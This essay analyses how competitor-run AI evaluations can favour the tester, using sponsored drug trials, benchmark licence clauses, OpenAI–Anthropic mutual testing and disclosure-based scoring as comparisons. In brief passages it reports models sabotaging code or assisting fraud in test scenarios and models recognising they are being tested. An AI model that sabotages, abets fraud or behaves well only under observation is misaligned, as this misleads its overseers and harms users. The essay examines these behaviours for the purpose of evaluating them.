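Two reports are too few to show how often a competitor's test favours the company that ran it. Medicine has a much larger record, because drug companies regularly pay for trials that compare their own drug with a competitor's. These trials are the closest well-measured parallel to an AI company's behavioural comparison, because the sponsor sells one of the products, chooses the design and usually has a say in what gets published.

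Heres and colleagues (2006) found 42 reports of trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, 33 of them sponsored by a drug company. They removed the drugs' names and doses from the abstracts of the sponsored trials and asked two physicians, who didn't know the sponsors, to judge which drug had done better. In 90% of these trials, they chose the sponsor's drug. The paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, summarizes the pattern.

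Sponsors' high success rate could reflect good judgement, since a sensible company pays for a large trial only if earlier evidence suggests that its drug will win. But this can't explain the antipsychotic trials on its own, because different companies' trials of the same pair of drugs reached opposite conclusions. At least some of the sponsors won because of how the trial was designed or how its results were written up.

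Flacco and colleagues (2015) used a broader sample. They took a random half of the randomised trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared treatments head to head in at least 100 patients. Companies had funded 182 of these. The company-funded trials had 2.8 times the odds of a result favourable to the experimental treatment. If half of the other trials had favourable results, that odds ratio would mean about 74% of the company-funded ones did.

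The effect was greatest in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. Researchers set a margin in advance, say 10 percentage points. If the old drug cures 75% of patients and the new one 72%, and the data rule out a gap larger than 8 points, the trial counts as a success even though the new drug may be worse. Of the 57 company-funded trials that used this design or the similar equivalence design, 55 gave the sponsor the result it wanted. An AI vendor that describes its model as "on a par with" a rival's makes the same sort of claim, usually without stating a margin.

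*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), pooled 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The review includes many trials against a placebo, so it provides less evidence about rivalry than the other two do. Its most useful finding for buyers is that sponsored studies did no worse on standard quality checks such as random assignment of patients, and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which drug), so a buyer who checks only that a test was carefully run would miss most of the problem.

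### How honest data can favour the sponsor

A company can make a competitor's drug look less safe without falsifying anything, by choosing the dose at which it is tested. In 1997 Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, published a trial in which patients on Janssen's risperidone took between 4 and 12 milligrams a day, about 7 on average. Risperidone causes more movement problems at higher doses, and Lilly's trial found fewer of these with olanzapine. In 2001 a trial funded by Janssen used 2 to 6 milligrams of risperidone, averaging just under 5. In that trial the two drugs caused movement problems about equally often, and risperidone caused less weight gain.

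The sponsor also chooses the endpoint, meaning the outcome that decides the trial. In 2000 the maker of the painkiller celecoxib published a comparison in which patients had fewer serious stomach ulcers after six months on celecoxib than on two older painkillers. The underlying trials had run for longer. In 2002 Jüni and colleagues pointed out in the *British Medical Journal* that almost all the ulcer complications in the later months had occurred in patients taking celecoxib, and that its advantage had disappeared in the complete results.

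Companies can also keep quiet about trials they lose. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with the US Food and Drug Administration's files on all 74 registered studies. The agency judged 38 of the studies positive, and the companies published all but one of those. Of the other 36 studies, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that suggested a positive result. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the agency's figure was 51%. Most of these trials compared a drug with a placebo, but a company has at least as much reason to hide a loss to a rival.

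An AI company can do all of this more easily. The model's configuration is the equivalent of the dose. In OpenAI's tutor test, Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off beat Opus 4 with reasoning switched on by a wide margin, so a tester who wanted to make Claude look worse could pick whichever setting did so and describe it accurately. OpenAI generally left reasoning on and labelled the exceptions. A tester could also choose an old or inexpensive version of the rival's model, and measure either errors or refusals, depending on which favoured its own product. Selective publication is easier too, because a drug trial takes years and its patients and doctors know it took place, while a software company can run fifty tests in a weekend and publish the best three.

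An AI test is much easier to repeat than a drug trial, so a rated company or an outsider who has the test materials can expose a bad test in days. But drug trials are supervised by ethics boards and regulators, and sponsors still won most of them. It would be surprising if less supervised AI testing did better, unless easy repetition makes up for the lack of supervision.

### What registration changed

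Medicine dealt with hidden results mainly through trial registration. Before recruiting patients, researchers enter a trial in a public database and state which treatments they will compare, at what doses, and which outcome will decide the result. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish trials that had not been registered at the start, and a 2007 US law also required many sponsors to post their results.

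Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers normally registered trials and committed to an outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things also changed, including the quality of the ordinary treatment that new drugs were compared with. Still, the fall from 57% to 8% suggests that many of the earlier successes resulted from researchers' freedom to choose the outcome afterwards.

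Registration works only if someone checks. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with what the researchers had promised to measure, and found discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter in 58. Registration also leaves the design to the sponsor, so a company can register a trial with an unfair dose, though it can't easily conceal the dose or drop the trial unnoticed. Flacco and colleagues found that companies registered their trials more often than other researchers did, and still got favorable results more often.

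An AI vendor could adopt the idea with little effort. Before testing, it would publish the list of tests, the exact version and settings of each model, and the measure that will decide each result. It would then report the results of every test. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did this in 2025. OpenAI used existing internal tests with minimal changes, which gave it less room to design a test around Claude's weak points, but those tests were built around its own models.

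### Who may run the test

A competitor can't test a product without access to it, and suppliers sometimes use their terms of service to control whether the results are published. The best-known restriction is the DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish performance tests without the supplier's consent. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests of several database systems, in which Oracle's did badly. By DeWitt's account, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called DeWitt's department head and demanded that DeWitt be fired. Oracle later added the ban to its licence, and other database companies did the same.

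A clause that requires the supplier's consent to publish test results can mislead buyers even when every published result is accurate, because the supplier can consent only to the tests it wins. Courts don't always accept such clauses. In 2003 a New York court ordered Network Associates, which made the McAfee antivirus software, to stop using terms that barred customers from publishing reviews or test results without permission.

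The large AI developers' terms instead mainly restrict what a competitor may do with what it learns. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, and OpenAI's terms contained a similar rule about using its models' output. A company can test a rival's model under such terms, but it's less clear how it may use the results. If OpenAI finds that Claude handles a conversation about self-harm better than GPT does, it can presumably have its engineers work on the problem, but training GPT on Claude's replies would break Anthropic's rule. Plenty of useful safety work falls between these two cases.

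In August 2025, the same summer as OpenAI and Anthropic's joint exercise, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. OpenAI's staff had been connecting Claude to internal tools and comparing it with their own models on coding, writing, and responses to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and defamation. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using its coding tools before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

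According to TechCrunch, the team that lost its access had not taken part in the joint exercise. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the site that the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. Anthropic had a plausible commercial reason for its decision, and nothing suggests that it was punishing an unwelcome test result. But the episode shows that a competitor's access depends on the goodwill of the company it is testing, and testers who know this may hesitate to publish harsh findings.

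### What reciprocity adds

Some of these problems shrink if the rated company can also test its rater. Amazon's cloud terms, for example, allow customers to publish benchmarks if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test and accept that Amazon may test their products in return. In November 2021 the data company Databricks removed its DeWitt clause and added a similar condition for competitors.

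Databricks publicised a test by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in which its system was 2.7 times as fast as that of its rival Snowflake. Snowflake ran the test on its own system and reported a time less than half as long as the researchers had measured. Databricks answered that Snowflake had used a ready-made copy of the test data instead of loading it by the official method. The dispute was bad-tempered, but a buyer who followed it saw how much Snowflake's speed depended on the way the data was prepared, which they would not have learned from either company's first announcement.

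The AI exercise was friendlier, and its main benefit was that it covered more kinds of behaviour. Anthropic tested areas outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whistleblowing and what OpenAI calls "Bizarre Behavior", and OpenAI found this useful for checking whether its models behave well beyond its own benchmarks. Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that no single research team can explore all the worthwhile ideas for such tests. The bank benefits in the same way from reading both Alder's table and Birch's. Testing each other also gives both companies a reason to be careful, because an unfair test is likely to prompt one in return.

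That mutual exposure can also make companies too gentle with each other. Two firms that expect to repeat the exercise every year have a reason to choose tests that won't embarrass either of them, and readers can't see which tests they rejected. The 2025 reports contain enough bad news about both companies to suggest that they did little of this, but the problem might be worse in a regular arrangement with more money at stake. Of the 182 company-funded drug trials that Flacco and colleagues examined, 23 had two company sponsors, and only three of those truly compared the sponsors' products with each other.

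Reciprocity is also hard to sustain. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a new agreement. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story, the deal would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's released models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies then dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

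Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests several obstacles to this kind of testing. The tester learns where a rival's product is weak and collects the answers it would need to train a cheaper imitation. The tested company receives a written warning, so if it releases the model anyway and something goes wrong, a court may treat the risk as known. Ehsan expects companies that stay out of such schemes to avoid that written record, which makes a voluntary scheme unstable. He may be right about the incentives, but nobody has shown that they ended this particular deal. For customers, the written record is one of the best features of testing, because it gives the tested company a strong reason to fix the fault.

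*Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, proposed in July 2026 that rival labs review the most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Pre-release review could stop a dangerous model from reaching anyone, which testing released models can't do. It would also give every reviewer an early look at its competitors' products and a possible excuse to delay them. The bank needs pre-release review less because it can only buy released models, and it learns more from testing the version on sale.

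One-way testing has meanwhile continued, because it requires little more than an account with the competitor. The index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 update to Petri, a public test kit, with new model comparisons, and July case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Anyone can rerun Petri's public scenarios, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made the tool a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. A public test kit can partly substitute for reciprocal testing, because a rated company that can repeat a test doesn't need an invitation to run its own.

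Some weaknesses remain however many companies take part. OpenAI found that both o3 and Opus 4 sometimes recognized that they were being tested, and if a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the results will mislead both its maker and its rival. Mutual testing by two large developers doesn't give the bank any information about the smaller suppliers on its list, and Ehsan warns that it could become a mutual certificate that keeps them out of the market. Outside testers have no rival product to sell, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes doubts about their independence too. A competitor that wants to compare how suppliers handle chat logs or reported faults has to rely on the documents, which often don't exist.

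## Scoring what a company has not published

Anyone who builds a table comparing suppliers from their documents soon reaches a row where one of them has published nothing. Alder's website describes how its assistant masks customers' names, but not how often anyone checks which employees have read the chat logs. Alder may check every week or never. Whoever fills in the table still has to put something in that cell, and the choice can decide which supplier ranks first.

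### Four ways to fill an empty cell

Suppose a table has ten yes-or-no questions that all count the same. Birch has answered every one in public, with seven yeses and three noes, so it scores 70%. Alder has published five yeses and one no, and nothing about the other four.

The author can give Alder zero for the four blanks. This is absence-of-evidence scoring, which gives a company no credit on a criterion when the scorer finds no public evidence that the company meets it. The author can also leave the blanks out and grade Alder only on the six questions it answered, or estimate the missing answers, counting the four blanks as two yeses if half of similar companies have the practices in question. Or the author can mark the cells "unknown" and report the lowest and highest scores Alder could have.

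| What the author does with a blank | Alder | Birch | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it as zero | 50% | 70% | Birch |
| Leaves it out | 83% | 70% | Alder |
| Estimates it at one half | 70% | 70% | A tie |
| Marks it unknown | 50–90% | 70% | Can't tell |

These rules also reward different behaviour. Suppose Birch deletes the pages that contain its three noes. If the author leaves blanks out, Birch's score rises from 70% to 100%. If the author counts each blank as one half, it rises to 85%. If the author counts blanks as zero, it stays at 70%. Of the three rules that produce a single score, only counting blanks as zero does not reward a company for hiding bad news, and that is the best argument for it. But it does not reward disclosure either, since an admitted no and a blank earn the same mark.

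### How LSEG marks a silent company

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) now sells the ESG scores that Berg and colleagues studied as Refinitiv scores. Under the method LSEG (2026) published in July, a company's score is based on up to 186 measures. LSEG takes these only from information companies have made public and does not estimate any.

Some of the measures are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a water efficiency policy. A company gets a 1 if it has published such a policy. It gets a 0 if it has no policy, if it gives only partial information, or if LSEG's researchers find nothing. A company with an unpublished policy therefore scores the same as one with no policy. LSEG makes an exception for whether a company operates in certain "critical" countries. If the company publishes nothing about this, LSEG assumes it does not operate there.

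LSEG then turns each mark into a percentile rank, which places the company among its peers:

score = (companies with a worse value + half of the companies with the same value) ÷ (all companies with a value)

Suppose ten software companies are scored on whether they have a policy on protecting personal data. Four have published one and six have not, although three of the six have an internal policy. A company's score is the number of companies below it plus half the number level with it, including itself, divided by the total number of companies. Each of the four publishers has six companies below it and four level with it, so it scores (6 + 4/2) ÷ 10 = 0.8. Each of the other six has none below it and six level with it, so it scores (0 + 6/2) ÷ 10 = 0.3, whether or not it has an internal policy.

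If those three now put their policies online, seven companies score (3 + 7/2) ÷ 10 = 0.65 and the remaining three score (0 + 3/2) ÷ 10 = 0.15. All ten scores change, and the original four publishers lose 0.15 each, though no company has changed how it protects data. But the new scores sort the companies correctly, which the old ones didn't.

In practice the penalty for not publishing may be larger. In LSEG's worked example, five of 12 water utilities have an emissions policy and score 0.79, which matches the formula. The other seven would score 0.29 by the formula, but LSEG gives them all 0, both the three with a "no" on record and the four with no answer. If LSEG scored the ten software companies the same way, the three with unpublished policies would trail the publishers by 0.8 instead of 0.5.

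LSEG handles numerical measures differently. If a company doesn't report its carbon emissions, LSEG leaves that measure out and ranks only the companies that do. It then adds up each company's marks and ranks the totals, so a measure it leaves out adds nothing. In the worked example, the heaviest emitter of the 11 utilities that reported a figure still earns 0.045 for it, so a utility that reports very high emissions does slightly better than one that reports none.

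LSEG's weights add to the pressure, because topics such as data privacy and human rights count for more in industries where more companies disclose. A company that publishes nothing therefore loses the most on subjects its peers write about and fairly little on subjects the whole industry avoids. This is fair to the companies, since it judges them by what is usual in their industry, but a buyer may care most about one of the avoided subjects.

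LSEG does the opposite for scandals. It tracks 23 kinds of controversy in the world's media and gives a company with none a perfect 100. Both defaults can make sense. Journalists look for scandals whether or not the company likes it, so a clean record is informative. A missing data policy is harder to interpret because nobody but the company is likely to publish one.

LSEG's letter grades combine performance and disclosure. A D stands for "poor relative ESG performance and insufficient degree of transparency", so an investor who sees one can't tell whether the company performs badly, discloses little, or both.

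### When silence should count as bad news

Economists have a good argument for assuming the worst of a silent seller. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom analysed a salesman who may withhold information about his product but can't lie, and concluded that buyers should expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result that year in an article on warranties. The process they describe is called unravelling.

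Suppose ten suppliers score from 1 to 10 on safety, one at each score, and each knows its own score and can prove it. If all ten stay silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5. The suppliers that score 6 to 10 can do better than that, so they publish. Buyers then know that a silent supplier scores between 1 and 5, which averages 3, so the suppliers at 4 and 5 publish too. The silent ones then average 2, so the supplier at 3 publishes, and the supplier at 2 soon follows. Every supplier except the worst has now published without a regulator requiring it. The worst gains nothing by publishing, and everyone can work out why it is silent.

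If the AI market worked this way, scoring a blank cell as zero would be roughly correct, but the argument depends on several conditions. The supplier must know the fact, and buyers must know that it knows. Buyers must be able to check what the supplier publishes, because otherwise bad suppliers would claim to be good. Publishing must be free, and buyers must infer from a supplier's silence that the news is bad.

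Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that when publishing has a cost, some companies rationally stay silent even if buyers reason perfectly. Suppose publishing costs each of the ten suppliers the equivalent of 3 points. The suppliers with 9 and 10 points publish, since they still have 6 and 7 left, more than the 5.5 that buyers assume of silent suppliers. That lowers the average of the others to 4.5, so the supplier with 8 publishes too. The remaining seven average 4, and the best of them, with 7 points, would also have 4 left after publishing, so it has no reason to publish. The seven silent suppliers therefore include some that are dangerous and some that are quite good, and scoring them all as zero would badly underrate the best.

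The condition about knowledge can fail too. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. A young AI company may be silent about how often its assistant leaks addresses because it has never measured this. That is a poor reason, but it is different from withholding a bad result.

Besides taking staff time, publishing can carry risks for an AI company. A description of its defences may help attackers, a published commitment may later be cited in a lawsuit, and a test report may show rivals how the company works. Some of these concerns are only excuses. But the risks vary from one practice to another, so missing information in one row of a table can be much more suspicious than in the next.

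Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people infer bad news from silence. One player saw a secret number and chose whether to show it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. The first player always knew the number, could show it for free and could not show a false one, so the experiment met the conditions for unravelling.

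The first players mostly behaved as the theory predicts, showing high numbers and withholding low ones. Many of the second players were not sceptical enough about the numbers they weren't shown, though they improved with repeated feedback on what had been hidden. Withholding benefited the first players because enough of the second players guessed generously. On average, the first players accurately predicted how the second players would respond, and those who expected trusting guesses withheld more.

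A bank that picks an AI supplier every few years, and rarely learns what the losing suppliers had kept quiet, is closer to the players who got no feedback. This is a second argument for scoring missing evidence as zero, because the score then reflects a sceptical inference that some readers would forget to make. But the experiment shows only that people are too trusting in a game where silence really is bad news, and an AI company may have good reasons to say nothing.

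### How much a buyer can infer from silence

A buyer can put numbers on this by guessing how common the practice is among similar suppliers and what share of the companies that follow it disclose that they do. The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that no company claims a practice it lacks.

Suppose half of all suppliers check who has read the chat logs, and 90% of those that check publish the fact. Of 100 suppliers, 50 check and 45 say so. Of the 55 that say nothing, 5 check, or about 9%, so a score of zero is fair for the silent suppliers. If only 20% of those that check publish the fact, 40 of the 90 silent suppliers check, or about 44%. That is close to the 50% the buyer started with, and a score of zero is wrong for almost half of the silent suppliers.

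The starting guess matters as much as the publishing rate. The table gives the chance that a silent supplier has the practice:

| Suppliers that have the practice | If 90% of them publish it | If 50% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 44% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% | 88% |

The bottom row covers dull, nearly universal practices, such as requiring staff to log in before they can read customer data. Few companies advertise these, so a scorer who gives zero to every company that doesn't mention them will usually be wrong. The top-left corner covers rare practices that companies like to boast about, which might include an outside audit of a model's dangerous abilities. A supplier that doesn't mention such an audit probably hasn't had one.

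A buyer can also change the publishing rate by asking the supplier directly. Suppose the bank asks Alder who reviews the chat logs. Nearly every supplier that has someone reviewing them will say so to a customer with money to spend, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Silence after a direct question therefore belongs in the left-hand column of the table, even if silence on a website belongs in the right-hand one.

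### Unpublished practice at AI companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of scoring AI companies on what they have not published. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, test their models, protect them from theft and report their limitations. The researchers turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items. Two of them separately scored every company on every item, 480 combinations in all, and settled disagreements with the rest of the team. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so the scores don't reflect anything published since.

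A company got a 1 for an item if its documents showed that it had met the item. A 0 could mean that the documents fell short or that the search had found none. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The two researchers gave the same first mark in 363 of the 480 cases, or 76%, and read the companies' documents differently in the rest.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The three items covered whether a company protects its weights with cybersecurity measures, looks for insider threats and limits access to the staff who need it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9% in one place, but its results for individual companies fit 17%.

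It's hard to believe that 11 large technology companies did none of these things. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness about security could undermine it, and that companies had promised to make their practices public under only one of the eight commitments. They note that the security promise doesn't really suit companies that largely don't develop models. Those companies must be among the 11 that scored zero, because the five that scored higher were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

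The researchers treated inapplicable items quite differently when scoring watermarking, which means marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them. Companies that made no image or audio models got the points anyway, and 14 of the 16 scored 100% on watermarking. Watermarking accounts for 4 of the 30 items. A company that works only with text and meets 7 of the other 26 would therefore score 11 out of 30, or 37%. For the same conduct, it would score 7 out of 26, or 27%, if the scorer left the four items out, and 7 out of 30, or 23%, if the scorer gave it zeros for them.

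Other low marks probably reflect what companies chose to publish. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, because the researchers wanted documents showing that the team had resources or authority, and most companies don't publish the powers of their internal departments. OpenAI and every other company except Anthropic got no credit for detecting insider threats.

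The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum is an industry association that has published guidance partly to help companies meet such commitments. Its members may manage risk better, or they may have more people who write policy documents. The same doubt applies to grades that count openness itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) attributes Anthropic's top overall grade partly to its "relatively strong transparency".

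Some companies publish safety results for very few of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published results to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models, though the companies could have tested them privately.

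This count shows a lot about what the companies disclose but very little about what they test. If they had tested half of the 857 models, the chance that a model without published results had been tested would be (50 − 3.6) ÷ (100 − 3.6), or 48%. If they had tested a tenth, it would be about 7%. Because companies publish so rarely, the lack of results for any one model hardly changes a buyer's initial estimate of whether it was tested, and the buyer has to base that estimate on other evidence.

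Some Chinese models have probably gone through safety tests that their developers never wrote up. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority, and that the authorities mainly look at information security and content. A buyer might reasonably guess that these companies have tested their chatbots for forbidden content and are much less likely to have tested them for, say, help with building weapons.

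Journalists face the same choice as scorers. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company "does not appear" to have run any safety tests before releasing its v3.2 model, because the model's system card mentioned none. The article immediately added that DeepSeek might have run tests and not published the results. A cross in the "safety testing" column of a table would leave out that caveat.

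### When the scorer is a competitor

LSEG and Wang et al. each apply the same rule to every company, and neither has a product in the comparison. A competitor that writes a table has full information about itself but only published information about the other companies.

Suppose Alder and Birch each have eight of the ten practices in Birch's table, and each has published five of them. Birch's marketing team fills in Birch's column from what it knows internally and gives Birch eight ticks. It finds public evidence for five of Alder's practices and writes "no public evidence" in Alder's other five rows. The table shows 80% for Birch and 50% for Alder, even though every cell is true and the two suppliers are identical in what they do and how much they publish.

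Birch could avoid this by marking itself only on public evidence, which would make the score 50% each. But Birch would still choose the rows. If it keeps only the five practices it has written about, and Alder has written about two of them, Birch wins by five to two. Alder could win by the same score with its own five. Unlike choosing rows to suit the author's strengths, choosing them to suit its publications works even when the suppliers have identical strengths, as long as they have published different things. It is also easier, because a company that plans a comparison for the spring can publish its policies in the winter and then compare everyone on having published them.

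A competitor's marketing team can also truthfully write "no public evidence" after searching for ten minutes. Wang and colleagues went through hundreds of documents with two scorers and an automated search, and still warned that they could have missed things, because companies retire old pages and bury important ones several layers deep. The marketing team may not have access to documents that customers can get, such as OpenAI's SOC 2 report. Alder can refute the accusation only by publishing something, possibly a document it had good reason to keep private.

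Careful wording tends to get lost on the way to the reader. "We found no public evidence that Alder reviews access to chat logs" becomes "not documented" in the table, then a red cross, and finally "Alder doesn't review access" in a sales call. Nothing supports the last version, though a salesperson may sincerely believe it.

However, a competitor may know better than an academic which omissions are suspicious. Birch works in the same trade and may know, for example, that every supplier that passes a certain audit puts the badge on its home page within a week. If so, Birch is right to treat a missing badge as a missing audit, and the bank would benefit from knowing that. Birch could say so in a footnote: "Suppliers with this certificate almost always display it, and we could not find it on Alder's site on 3 March." The bank would then know how often suppliers display the certificate, when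 Birch checked, and what to ask Alder.

### Showing what nobody knows

A table can also leave unknown answers blank. Alder, with five yeses, one no and four unknowns, scores between 50% and 90%, depending on the missing answers. Birch's 70% falls within that range, so the author can't rank the two, and an honest author would say so in the table.

A range is sometimes enough to rank two suppliers. If Alder had five yeses, four noes and one unknown, it would score between 50% and 60% and would be behind Birch whatever the missing answer was. One supplier is safely below another if its highest possible score is lower than the other's lowest. This becomes rare as the number of unknown answers grows. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a zero is never proof that a company lacks a practice, so OpenAI's range would run from 83% to 100%, and Apple's from 13% to 100%. On this strict reading, nobody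 could rank any of the 16 companies.

That is too cautious, because a buyer usually knows something about the blanks. If every unproved item has the same chance, q, of being met, OpenAI's 70-point lead over Apple shrinks to 70 × (1 − q), or about 39 points when q is 44%. Apple never overtakes OpenAI. Absence-of-evidence scoring therefore puts the companies in the right order but exaggerates the distance between them, as long as every zero is really a blank and q is the same for every company.

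The order can change when some companies have admitted a no, as Birch has. If each of Alder's four blanks has a 9% chance of being a yes, Alder's expected score is about 54%. With a 44% chance it is 68%, and with a chance above 50% it is higher than Birch's score. Scoring blanks as zero would put Alder 20 points behind whatever the chance. The bank can use the range to identify the four questions to ask Alder, and if Alder answers them, the bank doesn't need these estimates.

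Ranges also have a weakness, because a company can widen its range by publishing less. If Birch deletes its three noes, its score changes from 70% to a range of 70–100%, and a hurried reader may look only at the upper end. An author who shows ranges should probably sort the table by the lower end, so that no company can move up by withholding answers.

### The case for zero marks

Some scorers know that silence can be innocent and still give zeros, because they want companies to publish more. LSEG lists "transparency stimulation" among the principles of its method and says openly that a company that doesn't report on highly material subjects will lose marks. A supplier that really reviews its chat logs can fix a zero by writing a paragraph. One that doesn't review them has to start doing so, admit it, lie, or live with the zero. From the bank's point of view, all of these except the lie are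 an improvement on a blank that everyone politely ignores. (How companies actually respond to their scores is a separate question.)

Wang and colleagues make a related argument about fairness. They used only documents that the companies had chosen to publish, not leaks or press reports, so each company controlled its own score. Since the companies had made their promises in public and had often spoken in favour of transparency, it seems reasonable to ask them for public proof.

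The researchers also answer the objection about security. Each of the three items on protecting weights was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could say more without helping thieves. This is a good answer for any single item but a weaker one for all three together, since no company met all three, and the more of its defences a company describes, the more an attacker can piece together. A company could instead disclose that an outside auditor has checked its defences and keep the details private. A scorer who accepts that as evidence can still give zeros to companies that publish nothing, without asking any company to reveal details that would help an attacker.

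Giving zero marks for an undisclosed practice works best where the practice is easy to describe and hard to fake. It works poorly where the only evidence is a policy document, because it encourages companies to publish documents for show. It also weighs more heavily on small companies. A start-up with 12 employees may run its chatbot carefully but have nobody with time to write about it, while a large competitor has a department for that. LSEG leaves small companies out when it sets its weights because they tend to report less, but it still scores them on what they report.

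Scorers who want to encourage disclosure could also make the request easier to meet. Wang and colleagues recommend that promises to governments specify what evidence would count, and suggest that companies report six months after signing what they have done about each promise. If a company has known for six months what to publish and publishes nothing, buyers have a much better reason to assume the worst. A competitor could do something similar on a smaller scale by sending Alder the blank rows two weeks before publication and printing Alder's answers, or noting that it sent none.

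## Whether scores based on disclosure match what companies do

Even if Alder published an answer to every question in the table, the bank would still have to decide how well those written policies reflect Alder's behavior. Nobody has measured this for suppliers of AI assistants. Researchers have measured it for ESG ratings, across thousands of companies and almost two decades, and one pair of researchers has changed its conclusion.

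### Ratings that follow promises

An ESG agency's rating combines what a company says it will do, such as a policy on workplace safety, with what happened, such as the number of injuries. Bams and van der Kroft (2022), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, separated the two using 169 measures that Refinitiv had collected on 7,232 companies between 2003 and 2020. They counted reports, policies, activities and targets as promises, and they counted measured outcomes and controversies as results. Safety training, for example, counted as a promise, and the injury rate as a result.

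They scored the companies without choosing weights, so they didn't have to decide whether a policy matters more than a target. One company beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A company's score is the number of companies it beats minus the number that beat it, counting only companies in the same industry and year. Suppose there are three water companies. The first has both a leak policy and a leak target, the second has only the policy, and the third has only the target. The first beats the other two and scores 2. The second and third lose to the first, and neither beats the other, so each scores −1.

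The ratings sold by Refinitiv, MSCI and FTSE mostly followed companies' scores for promises and often ran opposite to their scores for results. The promises had not come true even 15 years later. A portfolio that held only the best-rated tenth of each industry had 217% more controversies than the market, 77% worse labour conditions and 40% higher emissions.

Publishing more also seemed to benefit companies financially. An EU directive made companies report more about sustainability without requiring them to improve it. Bams and van der Kroft compared German and Austrian companies, which had to comply, with Swiss ones, which did not. They estimated that the resulting rise in ratings cut companies' cost of capital by about 0.9 percentage points. If all this is right, companies normally get higher ESG ratings by disclosing more rather than by doing better, and investors bear the cost.

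### The same data, a kinder answer

The February 2026 draft of Bams and van der Kroft's *Tilting the wrong firms?* covers 9,130 companies in 77 countries from 2003 to 2022. Ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics, S&P and FTSE correlate strongly with companies' promises ("aspirations" in this draft) and only weakly with their performance. The 2022 finding that ratings reflect what companies say still holds, but the relation with performance is no longer negative.

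The finding about broken promises has not held up. Bams and van der Kroft compared promises with results on the same subject, such as privacy or waste, and found that companies with higher aspirations later improved more. Companies carried out their plans for green investment about three times as fast as they met targets for cutting emissions. They were also more likely to keep a promise to switch to cleaner suppliers than a promise to clean up their existing suppliers.

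Bams and van der Kroft also changed their interpretation of investors' behaviour. In both drafts, investors who had signed up to the UN's principles for responsible investment bought more of a company's shares when its promises improved, but not when its results did. In 2022 they called this an accident caused by inflated ratings, but in 2026 they see many of these investors as backing companies at an early stage of improvement.

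Several things changed between the drafts, including the sample, the years, the data cleaning and the choice of ratings, so it is hard to say which change reversed the result. Both results warrant some caution because they come from largely the same database. The later draft probably deserves more weight, because it has about twice as many observations and checks its scores against US government records of pollution and fines.

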